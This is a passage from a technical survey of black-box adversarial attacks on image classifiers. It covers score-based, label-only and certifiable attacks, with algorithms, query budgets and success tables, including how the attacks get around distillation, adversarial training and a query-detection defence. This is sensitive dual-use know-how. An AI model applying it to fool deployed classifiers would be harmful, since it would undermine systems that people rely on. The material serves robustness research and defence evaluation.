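NES compares scores at two nearby points. If a service rounds its scores to two decimal places and a small change to the input raises the score for "bus" from 0.0201 to 0.0204, the service returns 0.02 both times and the estimated slope is zero. Even without rounding, some classifiers have scores that are almost flat near the input, or so jagged that the local slope is not a useful guide, even though adversarial examples exist a little further away. This problem, called gradient masking, misleads white-box attacks as well as score-based estimates.

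*Square Attack* tested this with L2-limited attacks on an MNIST classifier trained to resist L-infinity changes, a setting where ordinary gradient attacks perform badly. The table shows how often the classifier still gave the correct label. Each black-box attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image, and any wrong label counted as a success.

| Attack | Accuracy left, L2 limit 2.0 | Accuracy left, L2 limit 2.5 |
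|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% |

The Square Attack, using only the classifier's scores, did better than a gradient attack with full access to the model. It tries changes large enough to cross a region where the scores are flat or jagged, and judges them by the score on the other side. SimBA is also a random search but did badly, so the size of the changes and the ability to replace old ones probably matter more than avoiding gradients. SignHunter did badly for a different reason, because it searches only a small fraction of the changes that an L2 limit allows.

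This advantage has been shown only for attacks that accept any wrong label. A targeted search still needs some trial changes that visibly raise the target label's score. If the target is "bus" and the classifier rounds its tiny score down to zero, the search gets no such signal.

### Keeping the target in view

If a classifier returns only the top k scores and "bus" isn't among them, neither NES nor random search can begin. Ilyas and colleagues solve this by starting with a photograph of a bus as the reference image.

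The attack first brings every colour value in the bus photograph to within a wide limit, ε = 0.5, of the corresponding value in the cat photograph. For example, a value that is 0.9 in the bus photograph and 0.2 in the cat photograph becomes 0.7. The attacker then alternates between using NES to raise the score for "bus", which the attacker can now see, and tightening the limit to pull the image closer to the cat photograph. By the time ε has shrunk to 0.05, the colour value in the example can be no higher than 0.25.

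"Bus" must stay among the k visible labels. If a step pushes it out, the attacker tries a shorter one. If the shortest step also fails, the attacker loosens the limit slightly and tightens it more slowly from then on. The target score therefore stays visible from the first query to the last, and the attack consists mostly of removing the bus from the image.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this method in its hardest form (k = 1), where the attacker sees only the top label and its score. They compared it with NES with access to all the scores and with an attack that uses only the top label. They attacked an Inception-v3 classifier with ε = 0.05 and random target labels.

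| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Every score | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The label-only test used 100 images instead of 1,000, so its success rate has a 95% interval of about 83% to 94%, which includes the result for the top score. With less information, the attacker mainly needs more queries. Some of the extra queries come from the attack's design, because shrinking the limit from 0.5 to 0.05 at the published step of 0.001 takes at least 450 rounds, and each round needs a new gradient estimate.

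In the last row, the attacker has no score, so it adds random noise to a candidate 50 times and uses the number of times the label is still "bus" in place of the score. Each probe therefore takes 50 queries instead of one, which explains the 54-fold rise in the median.

These results were important in 2018 because they showed that an attacker with enough queries could force a chosen label very reliably without a surrogate. The same team also tried the top-k method on Google's Cloud Vision service. The numbers now understate what attackers can do, since the Square Attack reached 100% success on the same architecture, with the same ε and access to full scores, using a quarter as many queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only ones.

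### Letting a surrogate propose

NES and SimBA waste most of their queries on directions that do little. A surrogate can suggest better ones, and the victim's scores show whether a suggestion works. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, built the attack GFCS on this idea. For a chosen label t, one round goes as follows:

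1. Compute the gradient of log p_t on a surrogate, and scale it to a fixed length.
2. Add it to the image, bring the result back within the L2 limit, and query the victim.
3. If the victim's score for t rises, keep the new image. Otherwise, try subtracting the gradient.
4. If both fail, try the next surrogate.
5. When every surrogate has failed, use the fallback, which tries random directions until one works. Then return to step 1.

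The fallback is necessary because a surrogate's gradient depends only on the current image. If that gradient fails against the victim, recomputing it from the same surrogate and image gives the same result. GFCS therefore gives each of the surrogate's labels a random weight between −1 and 1 and takes the gradient of the weighted sum of their scores. The resulting direction is random but still likely to affect a classifier. For a 299 by 299 colour image, this reduces the search from 268,203 dimensions to 1,000, one for each label.

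Lord and colleagues removed the fallback to see how much it contributes. The test was untargeted and used ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. Each attack was allowed 10,000 queries, and the L2 limit corresponded to changing every colour value by about 8/255.

| Victim | Median queries | Success with fallback | Success without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.9% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.9% | 75.9% |
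| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.6% | 38.3% |

The surrogate's gradients explain the very low median query counts, and the fallback explains much of the attack's reliability. On images that needed both, the fallback usually took about ten times as many queries as the gradients. With four surrogates, the attack needed the fallback less often. Its success rate on Inception-v3 rose to 80.2% without the fallback and was 99.4% with it.

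A surrogate helps so much because it supplies a gradient computed for the current image, which no fixed list of directions can match. Lord and colleagues showed this in a separate experiment. They collected adversarial examples for many images, extracted the most common directions among them and gave those directions to SimBA. SimBA worked about as well with these directions as with the smooth wave patterns, and GFCS was far faster than SimBA with either set.

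They also found that older attacks using surrogates had taken steps that were too small. SimBA-ODS, which uses only the random directions in GFCS's fallback, needed a median of 117 queries on VGG-16 with its default step size, but only 15 with a step ten times larger. Comparisons between hybrids can therefore reflect default settings as much as the methods.

There is less evidence on forcing a chosen label. With four surrogates and random targets on 1,000 images, GFCS was clearly faster than SimBA-ODS, but Lord and colleagues published these results only as curves and compared no other attacks. GFCS checks each proposal against the victim, so a surrogate that transfers poorly wastes queries but can't move the image away from the target.

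Lord and colleagues do not say whether real attackers have both scores and a good surrogate. Their surrogates and victims were all trained on ImageNet, so the low query counts apply to an attacker who already knows the victim's labels and has a classifier trained on the same images.

### Recent targeted results

Several recent score-based attacks aim at a label that nobody chose in advance. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) starts with an untargeted attack and, early in the run, fixes the highest-scoring wrong label as the target. This raised the success rate of random-search attacks by up to 27 points. The untargeted versions only lowered the true label's score, which let them drift from one wrong label to another. Fixing a target didn't help Bandits or attacks with a margin loss.

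Chen and colleagues also aim at the runner-up label. They regenerate the photograph with a diffusion model and use the victim classifier's scores to adjust the model's internal image at each step. With 720 queries per image, the attack reduced average accuracy across 11 victim classifiers to 12.1%, while the best transfer attack they tested reduced it to 17.7%. But the runner-up is often the easiest label to reach, and the attack doesn't limit how much the pixels can change in the end. Neither paper's results therefore show how often an attacker could force the label "bus" within a given ε.

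*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests chosen labels and extends the goal from one label to several. The attacker picks K labels and succeeds only if they fill the victim's top K places, in any order. This differs from the top-k access described above because the attack needs every score.

GSBA^K first estimates the gradient from scores, using smooth random noise, and moves away from the original image until the target labels rank highest. In an ablation with one target label, this took a median of about 1,800 queries and ended at an L2 distance of 9.8. To reduce that distance, the second phase finds the boundary of the target region, estimates the gradient there and searches along a semicircle between the current image and the original. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the current image is, so each successful search reduces the visible change.

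The main tests used 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-50 as the model under attack. The table gives targeted success rates for an L2 limit of 4, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 2.6/255.

| Labels to force | Square Attack, 10,000 queries | GSBA^K, 10,000 queries | Square Attack, 40,000 queries | GSBA^K, 40,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 71.6% | 79.6% | 98.6% |
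| 2 | 19.1% | 45.1% | 52.4% | 92.0% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 27.3% | 31.8% | 78.8% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 15.0% | 19.7% | 63.4% |

For a single label, 98.6% is a strong result under such a tight limit, but it requires many queries, and the rate is only 36.3% with 5,000. The size of the limit matters just as much. At 10,000 queries, GSBA^K succeeded 23.4% of the time with an L2 limit of 2 and 90.5% with a limit of 6.

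The comparison probably favors GSBA^K somewhat, because the Square Attack works best under an L-infinity limit. In the Square Attack paper's own targeted L2 test, the attack succeeded on 66.5% of images, fewer than Bandits (75.5%) or SimBA-DCT (74.5%). For two or more labels, Reza and colleagues also gave it a margin loss, the kind that had already worked poorly for it with one target. That choice may explain some of the gap in the lower rows, but probably not all of it, because GSBA^K was already far ahead with one label.

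The task is also easier than it sounds because Reza and colleagues took each target set from the victim's top K labels for a second photograph, so the labels naturally go together. In a smaller test, they compared different choices of target labels on a 20-label classifier that recognises several objects per picture. With an L2 limit of 4 and 40,000 queries, GSBA^K forced the two most likely wrong labels on 83 of 100 images and two random labels on 53. The Square Attack succeeded on 66 and 15. An attacker who wants an arbitrary pair, such as "bus" and "sofa" on a photograph of a cat, should expect results closer to the lower figures.

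## Attacks that see only the label

Many classifiers return only a label, without scores. The 2018 attack that used repeated noisy queries in place of a score took a median of 2.7 million queries. Most label-only attacks instead work at the boundary between two labels, because every label returned there shows which side the image is on, while small changes deep inside a label's region never change the label.

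### Walking along the boundary

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues meets the goal first and reduces the change afterwards. To get the cat photograph labeled "bus", the attacker starts from a reference image of a bus and gradually turns it into the cat photograph without losing the label. If D is the current distance from the cat photograph, one round goes as follows:

1. Step sideways. Draw random noise, scale its length to δ·D, and adjust the result so that its distance from the cat photograph is still D.
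2. Query the victim. If the label is no longer "bus", go back and draw new noise.
3. Step towards the cat photograph by a small fraction η of D, and query again.
4. If the label is still "bus", keep the new image. Otherwise, return to the image from the start of the round.

With η = 0.01, for example, 100 successful rounds reduce the distance to about 37% of its starting value.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of those steps should keep the label. The attack shortens the steps when far fewer do, because they are then too long for the shape of the boundary, and lengthens them when half or more do. It adjusts η in the same way, based on how often the inward steps succeed. Close to the original, little room is left to move inward, so η shrinks, and the attack has converged when η approaches zero.

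In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started from an image of a Dalmatian and moved towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see only the cat, but the classifier still output "Dalmatian". In the targeted tests, the Boundary Attack's final median L2 distance was larger than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had full access to the gradient, by about 5% on CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour images with ten labels), 16% on MNIST and 32% on ImageNet. Ten runs on one image ended at two different solutions at similar distances, so the attack's random choices seem to matter little, at least for that image.

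### The argument for reliability

Brendel and colleagues call such attacks reliable because every other kind depends on something a defender can disrupt. A defender can stop gradient-based attacks by making the gradient vanish. Adding randomness to the model, or making its scores flat around each image, disrupts estimates made from those scores. Training the target model on adversarial examples from several surrogate models blocks many transfer attacks. A label-only attack relies on the label, which the classifier must return to be useful.

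The Boundary Attack was tested on the distillation defence, which trains the network at a high softmax temperature T and then runs it at T = 1. In effect, this multiplies the raw scores by T, so with a temperature of 20, a lead of 3.4 for "cat" over "bus" becomes a lead of 68. The probabilities become almost exactly 0 and 1 and the cross-entropy gradient disappears, but the label stays the same. Distillation had cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The Boundary Attack still worked, with a median distance 8% larger than on the ordinary network for MNIST and 52% larger for CIFAR-10. Any wrong label counted as a success, both in this test and in the paper's trials on commercial models from Clarifai.

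The argument is convincing for defences that hide information. Brendel and colleagues also hoped that label-only attacks would work against robust training, but such training can move the boundary further from the image, so an attack that follows the boundary also ends further away.

The number of queries is a more immediate problem. On ResNet-50, the untargeted attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image before it converged, while Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. At $1.50 per 1,000 images, 1.2 million queries would cost $1,800. Brendel and colleagues point out that the change to the image becomes hard to see long before the attack converges. But a high success rate after a million queries doesn't imply a high one after 5,000, and most later research has tried to reduce the number of queries.

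### Estimating which way the boundary faces

The Boundary Attack learns almost nothing from a failed step except, eventually, to take shorter ones. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, combines many answers into one direction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, describe this as random sampling to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. For an image x_b on the boundary, the attacker draws n random directions u_k, queries x_b + σu_k for each, and computes

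v = (1/n) Σ_k s_k·u_k,

where s_k is +1 if the victim outputs the target label and −1 if it doesn't.

Suppose the current image lies exactly on the boundary of the toy classifier whose target score was 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ plus a constant. The two directions used earlier, (1, 0.5, −1) and (0.5, −1, 0.5), both lead into the target region, so HopSkipJump counts both as +1 and averages them to (0.75, −0.25, −0.25), which has the wrong third sign. The score-based estimate from the same two directions had all three signs right because it gave four times as much weight to the direction in which the score rose four times as fast. The label doesn't show how fast the score rises, so HopSkipJump needs more directions for the same accuracy.

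In each round, the attack estimates v, jumps along it into the target region (trying shorter jumps if the image loses the target label), and moves back towards the original until it reaches the boundary again. An accurate v matters more as the image gets closer to the original, so later rounds use more directions. In one set of experiments, the number of directions started at 100 and could grow to 10,000, which is twice the whole query budget in many tests.

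### Searching over directions

Ray search describes the problem differently. The attacker stands at the original image x, picks a direction d and asks how far to go before the label becomes t:

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which f(x + r·d) = t.

If the ray never enters the target region, g(d) is infinite. For L2 attacks, d has length 1, so g(d) is the size of the change, and the best attack uses the direction with the smallest g(d). The attacker can optimise g(d) because it usually changes gradually as d turns, even though the label changes abruptly.

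The attacker measures g(d) by binary search. Suppose the label is "bus" at a distance of 60. If it is still "bus" at 30 but "cat" at 15, the boundary lies between 15 and 30, so the attacker next queries 22.5. Each query halves the interval, so 20 queries locate the boundary to within 0.0001. If the ray crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one crossing, not necessarily the nearest.

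OPT, the first of these attacks, estimates the slope of g along each random direction u as [g(d + σu) − g(d)]/σ. Each slope requires another binary search, so one gradient estimate with 200 directions would take about 4,000 queries.

Sign-OPT checks only whether g rises or falls when d is nudged to d + σu, which takes one query. It queries the victim at the old distance g(d) along the nudged direction. If the victim outputs the target label there, the target region is now nearer and g has fallen. Otherwise, g has risen. The attack adds up the random directions u, with a plus sign where g rose and a minus sign where it fell, and moves d in the direction opposite to the sum.

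Keeping only the signs loses surprisingly little alignment with the true gradient. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the average cosine of the angle between Sign-OPT's estimate and the true gradient. For q directions and N input numbers, it is about √(2q/(πN)). With exact slopes it would be about √(q/N). For 200 directions and a 224 by 224 colour picture, the two values are 0.029 and 0.036. Sign-OPT therefore loses about a fifth of the alignment but uses about 95% fewer queries.

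RayS, designed for L-infinity limits, searches for a direction without estimating a gradient. It considers only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, because strong white-box attacks often push every colour value to the edge of the limit. It starts with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole picture. It then flips the signs of the whole list, each half, each quarter and so on, and keeps a flip if g falls. Liu and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, this approaches the sign of the true gradient. They also point out that the fixed blocks are a weakness, because the effects of flipping a block cancel out if half its values should rise and half should fall.

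Yuan and colleagues ran RayS on an ImageNet classifier with ε = 0.03. Within 5,000 queries, it caused an error on 93.4% of images, compared with 19.2% for HopSkipJump. When they adapted RayS to force a chosen label on the same classifier, it failed on all 1,000 images, even with ε = 0.2.

### Adding a surrogate's gradient

Random directions are poor guesses, and a surrogate can supply better ones, which Ma and colleagues call priors. To get one, they follow the current ray on the surrogate until it reaches a boundary, which takes no queries to the victim. They then calculate how the surrogate's margin (the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score) changes at that point as the ray turns. The margin's gradient points the same way as the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance, which binary search can't provide directly.

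Their first method, Prior-Sign-OPT, finds the sign of a prior with one query, as it does for any other direction, and gives the prior no more weight than each random direction. With one prior and 199 random directions, even a prior that matched the true gradient perfectly would produce an estimate whose cosine similarity with that gradient was only 1/√200, about 0.07.

Prior-OPT instead measures how useful each prior is. It first makes the priors p_i and the random directions perpendicular to one another and scales them to length 1. It then combines the random directions into a single vector w, using one query for each sign, scales w to length 1 as well, and computes

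v = Σ_i [g(d + σp_i) − g(d)]/σ · p_i + [g(d + σw) − g(d)]/σ · w.

A prior along which g hardly changes gets almost no weight. Measuring the slope of g along each prior requires binary searches, so with two surrogates an estimate takes about 258 queries instead of 200.

The targeted test attacked GC ViT, a transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The L2 limit of 12.27 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 8/255. The table shows success rates. Every attack except Sign-OPT used two surrogates.

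| Attack | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.5% | 30.2% | 61.2% |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 15.8% | 40.2% | 66.0% |
| Prior-OPT | 24.7% | 41.0% | 60.7% |
| Prior-OPT without random directions | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |

The surrogates nearly tripled the success rate at 5,000 queries, but Prior-OPT's advantage had disappeared by 20,000. Ma and colleagues suggest that when a prior is only weakly related to the true gradient, the binary searches use more queries than their benefit justifies, so Prior-Sign-OPT, which uses fewer queries per step, overtakes Prior-OPT. The last row shows that without random directions the attack stopped improving early, much as GFCS did on some victims without its random fallback.

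Surrogates help less in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones, where Prior-OPT reached 98.3% on the same victim after 10,000 queries. One likely reason is that a ray that leads to "bus" on the victim may lead to another label on the surrogate. Prior-OPT then must target a different label on the surrogate, and the resulting gradient may have little relation to the label "bus".

Ma and colleagues' targets may also be easier than random ones. Each target was the next label in the list, and ImageNet's list often places related labels, such as dog breeds, side by side.

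### Adding momentum

In ARS-OPT, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, keep Sign-OPT's one-query test but change where the attack estimates the gradient. Alongside the current direction d, the attack maintains a second vector m, which accumulates earlier updates. One round goes as follows:

1. Look ahead to a mixture of the two, d̃ = (1 − α)d + αm.
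2. Estimate the gradient of g at d̃ instead of at d.
3. Update both vectors: d ← d̃ − g₁/L and m ← m − (ζ/α)·g₂.

Here g₁ is the direction that Sign-OPT would find, multiplied by the measured slope of g along it. On average, g₁ is much too short, because a few random directions capture little of the true gradient. The other estimate, g₂, is the same vector scaled up so that its average equals the true gradient. For 200 directions and a 224 by 224 picture, the scaling factor is about 1,200. L controls the step size, and the proof of convergence determines α and ζ.

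According to that proof, the gap between g and its lowest possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof applies to an idealised version of the attack and assumes that g is smooth and convex, so that a search can't get stuck at a local minimum above the lowest value. For a neural network, g need not be smooth or convex, so the experiments are better evidence.

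Xu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with the next label in the list as the target. PARS-OPT is ARS-OPT with surrogate models. ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions on a 56 by 56 grid, which leaves 9,408 numbers to search. The table gives the mean L2 distance, so lower is better.

| Attack | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, 20,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries | Swin, 20,000 queries |
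|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 32.95 | 19.52 | 21.73 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 27.53 | 16.28 | 25.27 | 19.95 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 21.44 | 17.98 | 21.45 | 18.33 |
| ARS-OPT | 24.02 | 12.69 | 12.99 | 6.96 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 17.23 | 12.32 | 12.20 | 6.90 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 15.37 | 7.38 | 8.31 | 3.79 |

Momentum helped far more on the Swin transformer than on Inception-v4. Its benefit also takes time to appear. After 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT and Sign-OPT both had a mean distance of about 65. The coarser grid, an old idea from score-based attacks, gave another large gain. Once the attack used this grid, surrogates no longer helped on Swin. Adding two raised the mean distance after 10,000 queries from 8.31 to 9.83.

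The 8.31 is below the 12.27 that Ma and colleagues allowed for pictures of this size, but a mean distance isn't a success rate.

### Finding a first direction

GuidedRay (Yuan et al., September 2026) addresses the problem that made RayS fail on every targeted ImageNet trial. RayS can improve a direction only if g(d) is finite for some direction it tries. Almost any large change is enough to start from when any wrong label will do, but brightening a cat photograph or flipping large blocks of signs has almost no chance of getting the photograph labeled "bus".

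Using a photograph of a bus to choose the direction helps RayS reach the label "bus", but it usually isn't enough. Suppose the cat photograph has the values (0.2, 0.5) in two places and the bus photograph has (0.9, 0.6). The differences are 0.7 and 0.1, but RayS keeps only their signs, so its ray moves both values up equally and never passes through the bus photograph. Yuan and colleagues built such directions for 5,000 ImageNet images and checked 200 points along each ray. Only 10.1% of the rays reached the target label, compared with 0.5% when they used photographs of other, random labels.

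Trying more directions helps only if they differ. In a test on CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues made sets of 200 directions for each combination of image and target. In the sets with the most similar directions, 38.1% of directions worked on average, but only 73% of the sets contained at least one that worked. In the most varied sets, 40.3% worked on average, and 98% of the sets contained at least one. If the directions in a set had succeeded independently, practically every set would have contained one that worked. The failures therefore cluster on certain images and targets, and a direction similar to one that failed tends to fail too.

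GuidedRay is built on these two findings:

1. Take a reference image of the target and alter it at random by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours.
2. Let d be the signs of the differences between the altered reference and the original.
3. Query one point on the ray, as far from the original (in L2 distance) as the altered reference is.
4. If the label isn't the target, discard d and return to step 1. This can reject a usable direction, but a full search along every ray would take many more queries.
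5. If it is the target, find g(d) by binary search and spend the remaining queries on RayS's block flips.

The results support the claim that the first direction is the bottleneck on ImageNet. With one reference image and up to 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found a first direction for 42.0% of images. The full attack, with 5,000 queries, succeeded on 40.2%. With ten references, the figures were 75.1% and 71.4%. Apparently, nearly all of the failed attacks never found a first direction. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the attack found a first direction for 41.2% of images but succeeded on only 30.4%, so refinement matters more there. The limit on CIFAR-100 was also much tighter.

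Yuan and colleagues report that the single query in step 3 accepts 47.2% of directions from unaltered ImageNet references, which doesn't fit the paper's other figures. One point on a ray can hardly succeed almost five times as often as a scan of 200 points, and 47.2% is also higher than the 42.0% the search achieved with up to 10,000 tries. The published averages imply that successful searches took about 1,100 queries each, which fits the lower figure better.

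The bottleneck also comes partly from how RayS works. HopSkipJump always has a starting point because it can start from the bus photograph itself, but it has difficulty getting close enough to the original in time. GuidedRay keeps looking until its queries run out, whereas an attacker could perhaps switch to HopSkipJump after a few hundred failed directions.

The table shows targeted success rates within 5,000 queries, with random target labels. Each attack except RayS received one reference image.

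| Dataset and limit | GuidedRay | Bounce | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | 81.0% | 69.5% | 51.8% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.03 | 30.4% | 26.1% | 16.6% | 3.0% |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.2 | 40.2% | 29.0% | 35.5% | 0.0% |

GuidedRay has a modestly higher success rate than HopSkipJump on ImageNet. Including queries used in failed attacks, GuidedRay needed about 8,600 queries per success and HopSkipJump about 10,700. The gap in success rate was smaller at 500 queries, where GuidedRay reached 17.1% and HopSkipJump 15.0%.

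More reference images made a much larger difference. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose to 57.9% with three references, 71.4% with ten and 77.4% with 30. Many attackers could realistically use this advantage, since bus photographs are easy to find, but it would be harder if the target were one particular person's face. The 77.4% isn't a fair comparison with HopSkipJump's 35.5%, because HopSkipJump had only one reference. With 30, it could at least have started from the most promising one.

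The ImageNet rates aren't directly comparable with those of the transfer attacks either, because ε = 0.2 is about three times the usual limit of 16/255. The difference from Ma and colleagues' test is larger. GuidedRay changes every colour value by the same amount, so its L2 distance can reach about 78 at this limit, more than six times the 12.27 they allowed.

Two ablations show that GuidedRay's search for a first direction and its orderly block flips both matter. When Yuan and colleagues gave RayS the direction from one reference image but no way to try others, it improved only slightly on CIFAR-100. When they kept GuidedRay's search but made the block flips random, the success rate fell from 81.0% to 69.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.4% to 23.2% on CIFAR-100.

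Liu and colleagues also argue that researchers have neglected the starting direction, but their attack accepts any wrong label. On ResNet-50, RayS's starting direction reached the boundary at an average L-infinity distance of 0.518. Liu and colleagues' starting direction, which is based on the frequencies in the original image, reached it at 0.078. A better start should matter most with very few queries. In Yuan and colleagues' untargeted ImageNet test, GuidedRay and RayS were already level at 500 queries.

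### When the boundary itself has moved

Ma and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks on defended classifiers. Yuan and colleagues also tried to force chosen labels, which tests the hope that label-only attacks would withstand robust training. They attacked two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with standard adversarial training and the other with a variant called TRADES. The table gives success rates within 5,000 queries at ε = 0.03.

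| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Bounce | 69.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Tangent | 51.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Sign-OPT | 8.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

These attacks don't use gradients or scores, so masking can't explain the drop. Adversarial training probably caused it by moving the boundary of the target region more than ε away from most images.

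Extra queries barely helped the older attacks against the adversarially trained classifier. Between 500 and 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump's success rate rose from 3.5% to 51.8% on the undefended classifier, but only from 0.9% to 1.2% on the adversarially trained one. GuidedRay's success rate on the adversarially trained classifier rose from 1.9% to 5.7%.

GuidedRay succeeded in 57 of 1,000 trials (95% interval 4.4% to 7.3%), which puts its lead over the other attacks well outside sampling error. The gap also shows that a failed label-only attack is weak evidence of safety, since at least 57 of the images had a targeted adversarial example within the limit on the adversarially trained classifier and HopSkipJump found only 12. Yuan and colleagues didn't report a white-box attack on the same classifiers, so the true number could be much higher.

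## Attacks that come with a guarantee

GuidedRay's best success rate on ImageNet, 77.4%, is an average over many photographs, so an attacker can't tell from it whether the attack will work on a particular one.

A guarantee is a proved lower bound on an attack's probability of success, or a proved upper bound on the number of attempts it needs, for one image and one victim classifier. It holds only if its assumptions do, so it is of little practical use if nobody can check them. An attack without a guarantee may well succeed more often than an attack with one.

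### Certifying a cloud of noisy images

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, look for a whole cloud of adversarial images instead of a single one. The cloud consists of a central image x_c plus random noise e, usually Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every colour value. The attacker sees only labels and wants a centre for which

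Pr[ f(x_c + e) ≠ y ] ≥ p,

where p is a threshold chosen in advance.

Nobody can calculate this probability exactly, but the attacker can estimate it by sampling. In each check, the attacker submits n noisy copies of the centre, counts the wrong labels and computes a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound L. If all n copies succeed, L solves Lⁿ = α, where 1 − α is the confidence level. For 200 successes in 200 samples at 99% confidence, L = 0.01^(1/200), or about 97.7%. The attacker can then be 99% confident that a new sample from the same cloud has at least a 97.7% chance of success, without submitting it to the victim.

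The calculation resembles the one for a measured success rate, but the 200 trials use noisy copies of one image instead of 200 different images. The trials are also independent, because the attacker draws the noise.

Hong and colleagues find a suitable centre in two ways. One uses a pretrained network as a surrogate and moves the centre until that network's features change substantially, allowing larger changes until a check succeeds. The other tries random images until one passes a check, then runs a binary search between that image and the original.

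### Moving the cloud closer

The centre is often further from the original than it needs to be. For Gaussian noise, the attacker can move it by any vector δ with

‖δ‖₂ ≤ σ · [ Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(p) ]

and still keep the success probability at p or above. Here Φ⁻¹(L) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share L of a normal distribution lies. With L = 97.7%, p = 90% and σ = 0.25, the limit is 0.25 × (2.00 − 1.28) = 0.18.

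The rule comes from the worst case for the attacker. Among all classifiers that mislabel 97.7% of the cloud, the move reduces that share most when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. (This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.) The centre of the cloud then lies 2 standard deviations beyond the boundary. Moving it 0.72 standard deviations closer leaves 1.28, which keeps 90% of the cloud mislabelled. With any other boundary, at least 90% stays mislabelled, so the attacker needs to assume only that the classifier doesn't change.

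The attacker repeats the check after each move and stops when L reaches p or the steps become negligible. The direction of each move is a compromise between heading straight for the original and avoiding the noisy copies that failed. Hong and colleagues use 99.9% confidence for each check, so after 17 checks the chance that any of the bounds is wrong is at most 1.7%.

### What the certificates covered

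In these tests, Hong and colleagues required p = 90% and counted any wrong label as a success.

| Dataset and noise | Images certified | Mean L2 distance, centre | Mean L2 distance, samples | Checks per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.10 | 94.2% | 3.96 | 7.39 | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 91.2% | 2.34 | 12.95 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | 90.0% | 0.43 | 19.41 | 11.4 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.10 | 99.8% | 16.78 | 41.80 | 32.6 |
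| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 99.6% | 16.78 | 87.47 | 17.0 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | 100% | 2.27 | 135.47 | 8.3 |

The success rates are high, but the attack needs many queries. Each check used 500 or 1,000 samples, so 17 checks took between 8,500 and 17,000 queries. In every row, the samples are also farther from the original in L2 distance than the common limit of 16/255 allows (about 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet).

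Most of the distance between the samples and the original image comes from noise, which moving the centre can't reduce. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, moving the centre cut its distance from the original from 1.35 to 0.49, but the samples' distance fell only from 11.46 to 11.20. With σ = 0.50 on ImageNet, the centre is almost the same as the original photograph, so the noise alone must cause most of the errors.

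Hong and colleagues' attack can use a diffusion model to remove some of the noise from a sample before submitting it. The guarantee still holds if the checks also use denoised samples, because the attacker can treat the denoiser as part of the victim. On CIFAR-10, denoising reduced the distance from 12.95 to 9.04 but doubled the number of checks.

Hong and colleagues used much weaker settings when comparing their attack with others, with σ = 0.025, p = 10% and 50 samples per check. At 99.9% confidence, 14 wrong labels out of 50 are enough to certify 10%, and even 50 out of 50 would certify only 87.1%. On an ImageNet classifier guarded by a system that looks for suspicious queries, the attack cut accuracy from 67.9% to 1.4%, with an average of 148 queries and an L2 distance of 13.74.

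That near-perfect result is a measured success rate, and the attacker could keep drawing samples until one worked. The certificate guarantees only that each sample has at least a 10% chance of success. Because the samples are independent, 44 of them give at least a 1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 99% chance of one success. An ordinary attack's average success rate provides no such guarantee for repeated attempts. However, the Square Attack reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 0% with an average of only 14 queries, but was detected.

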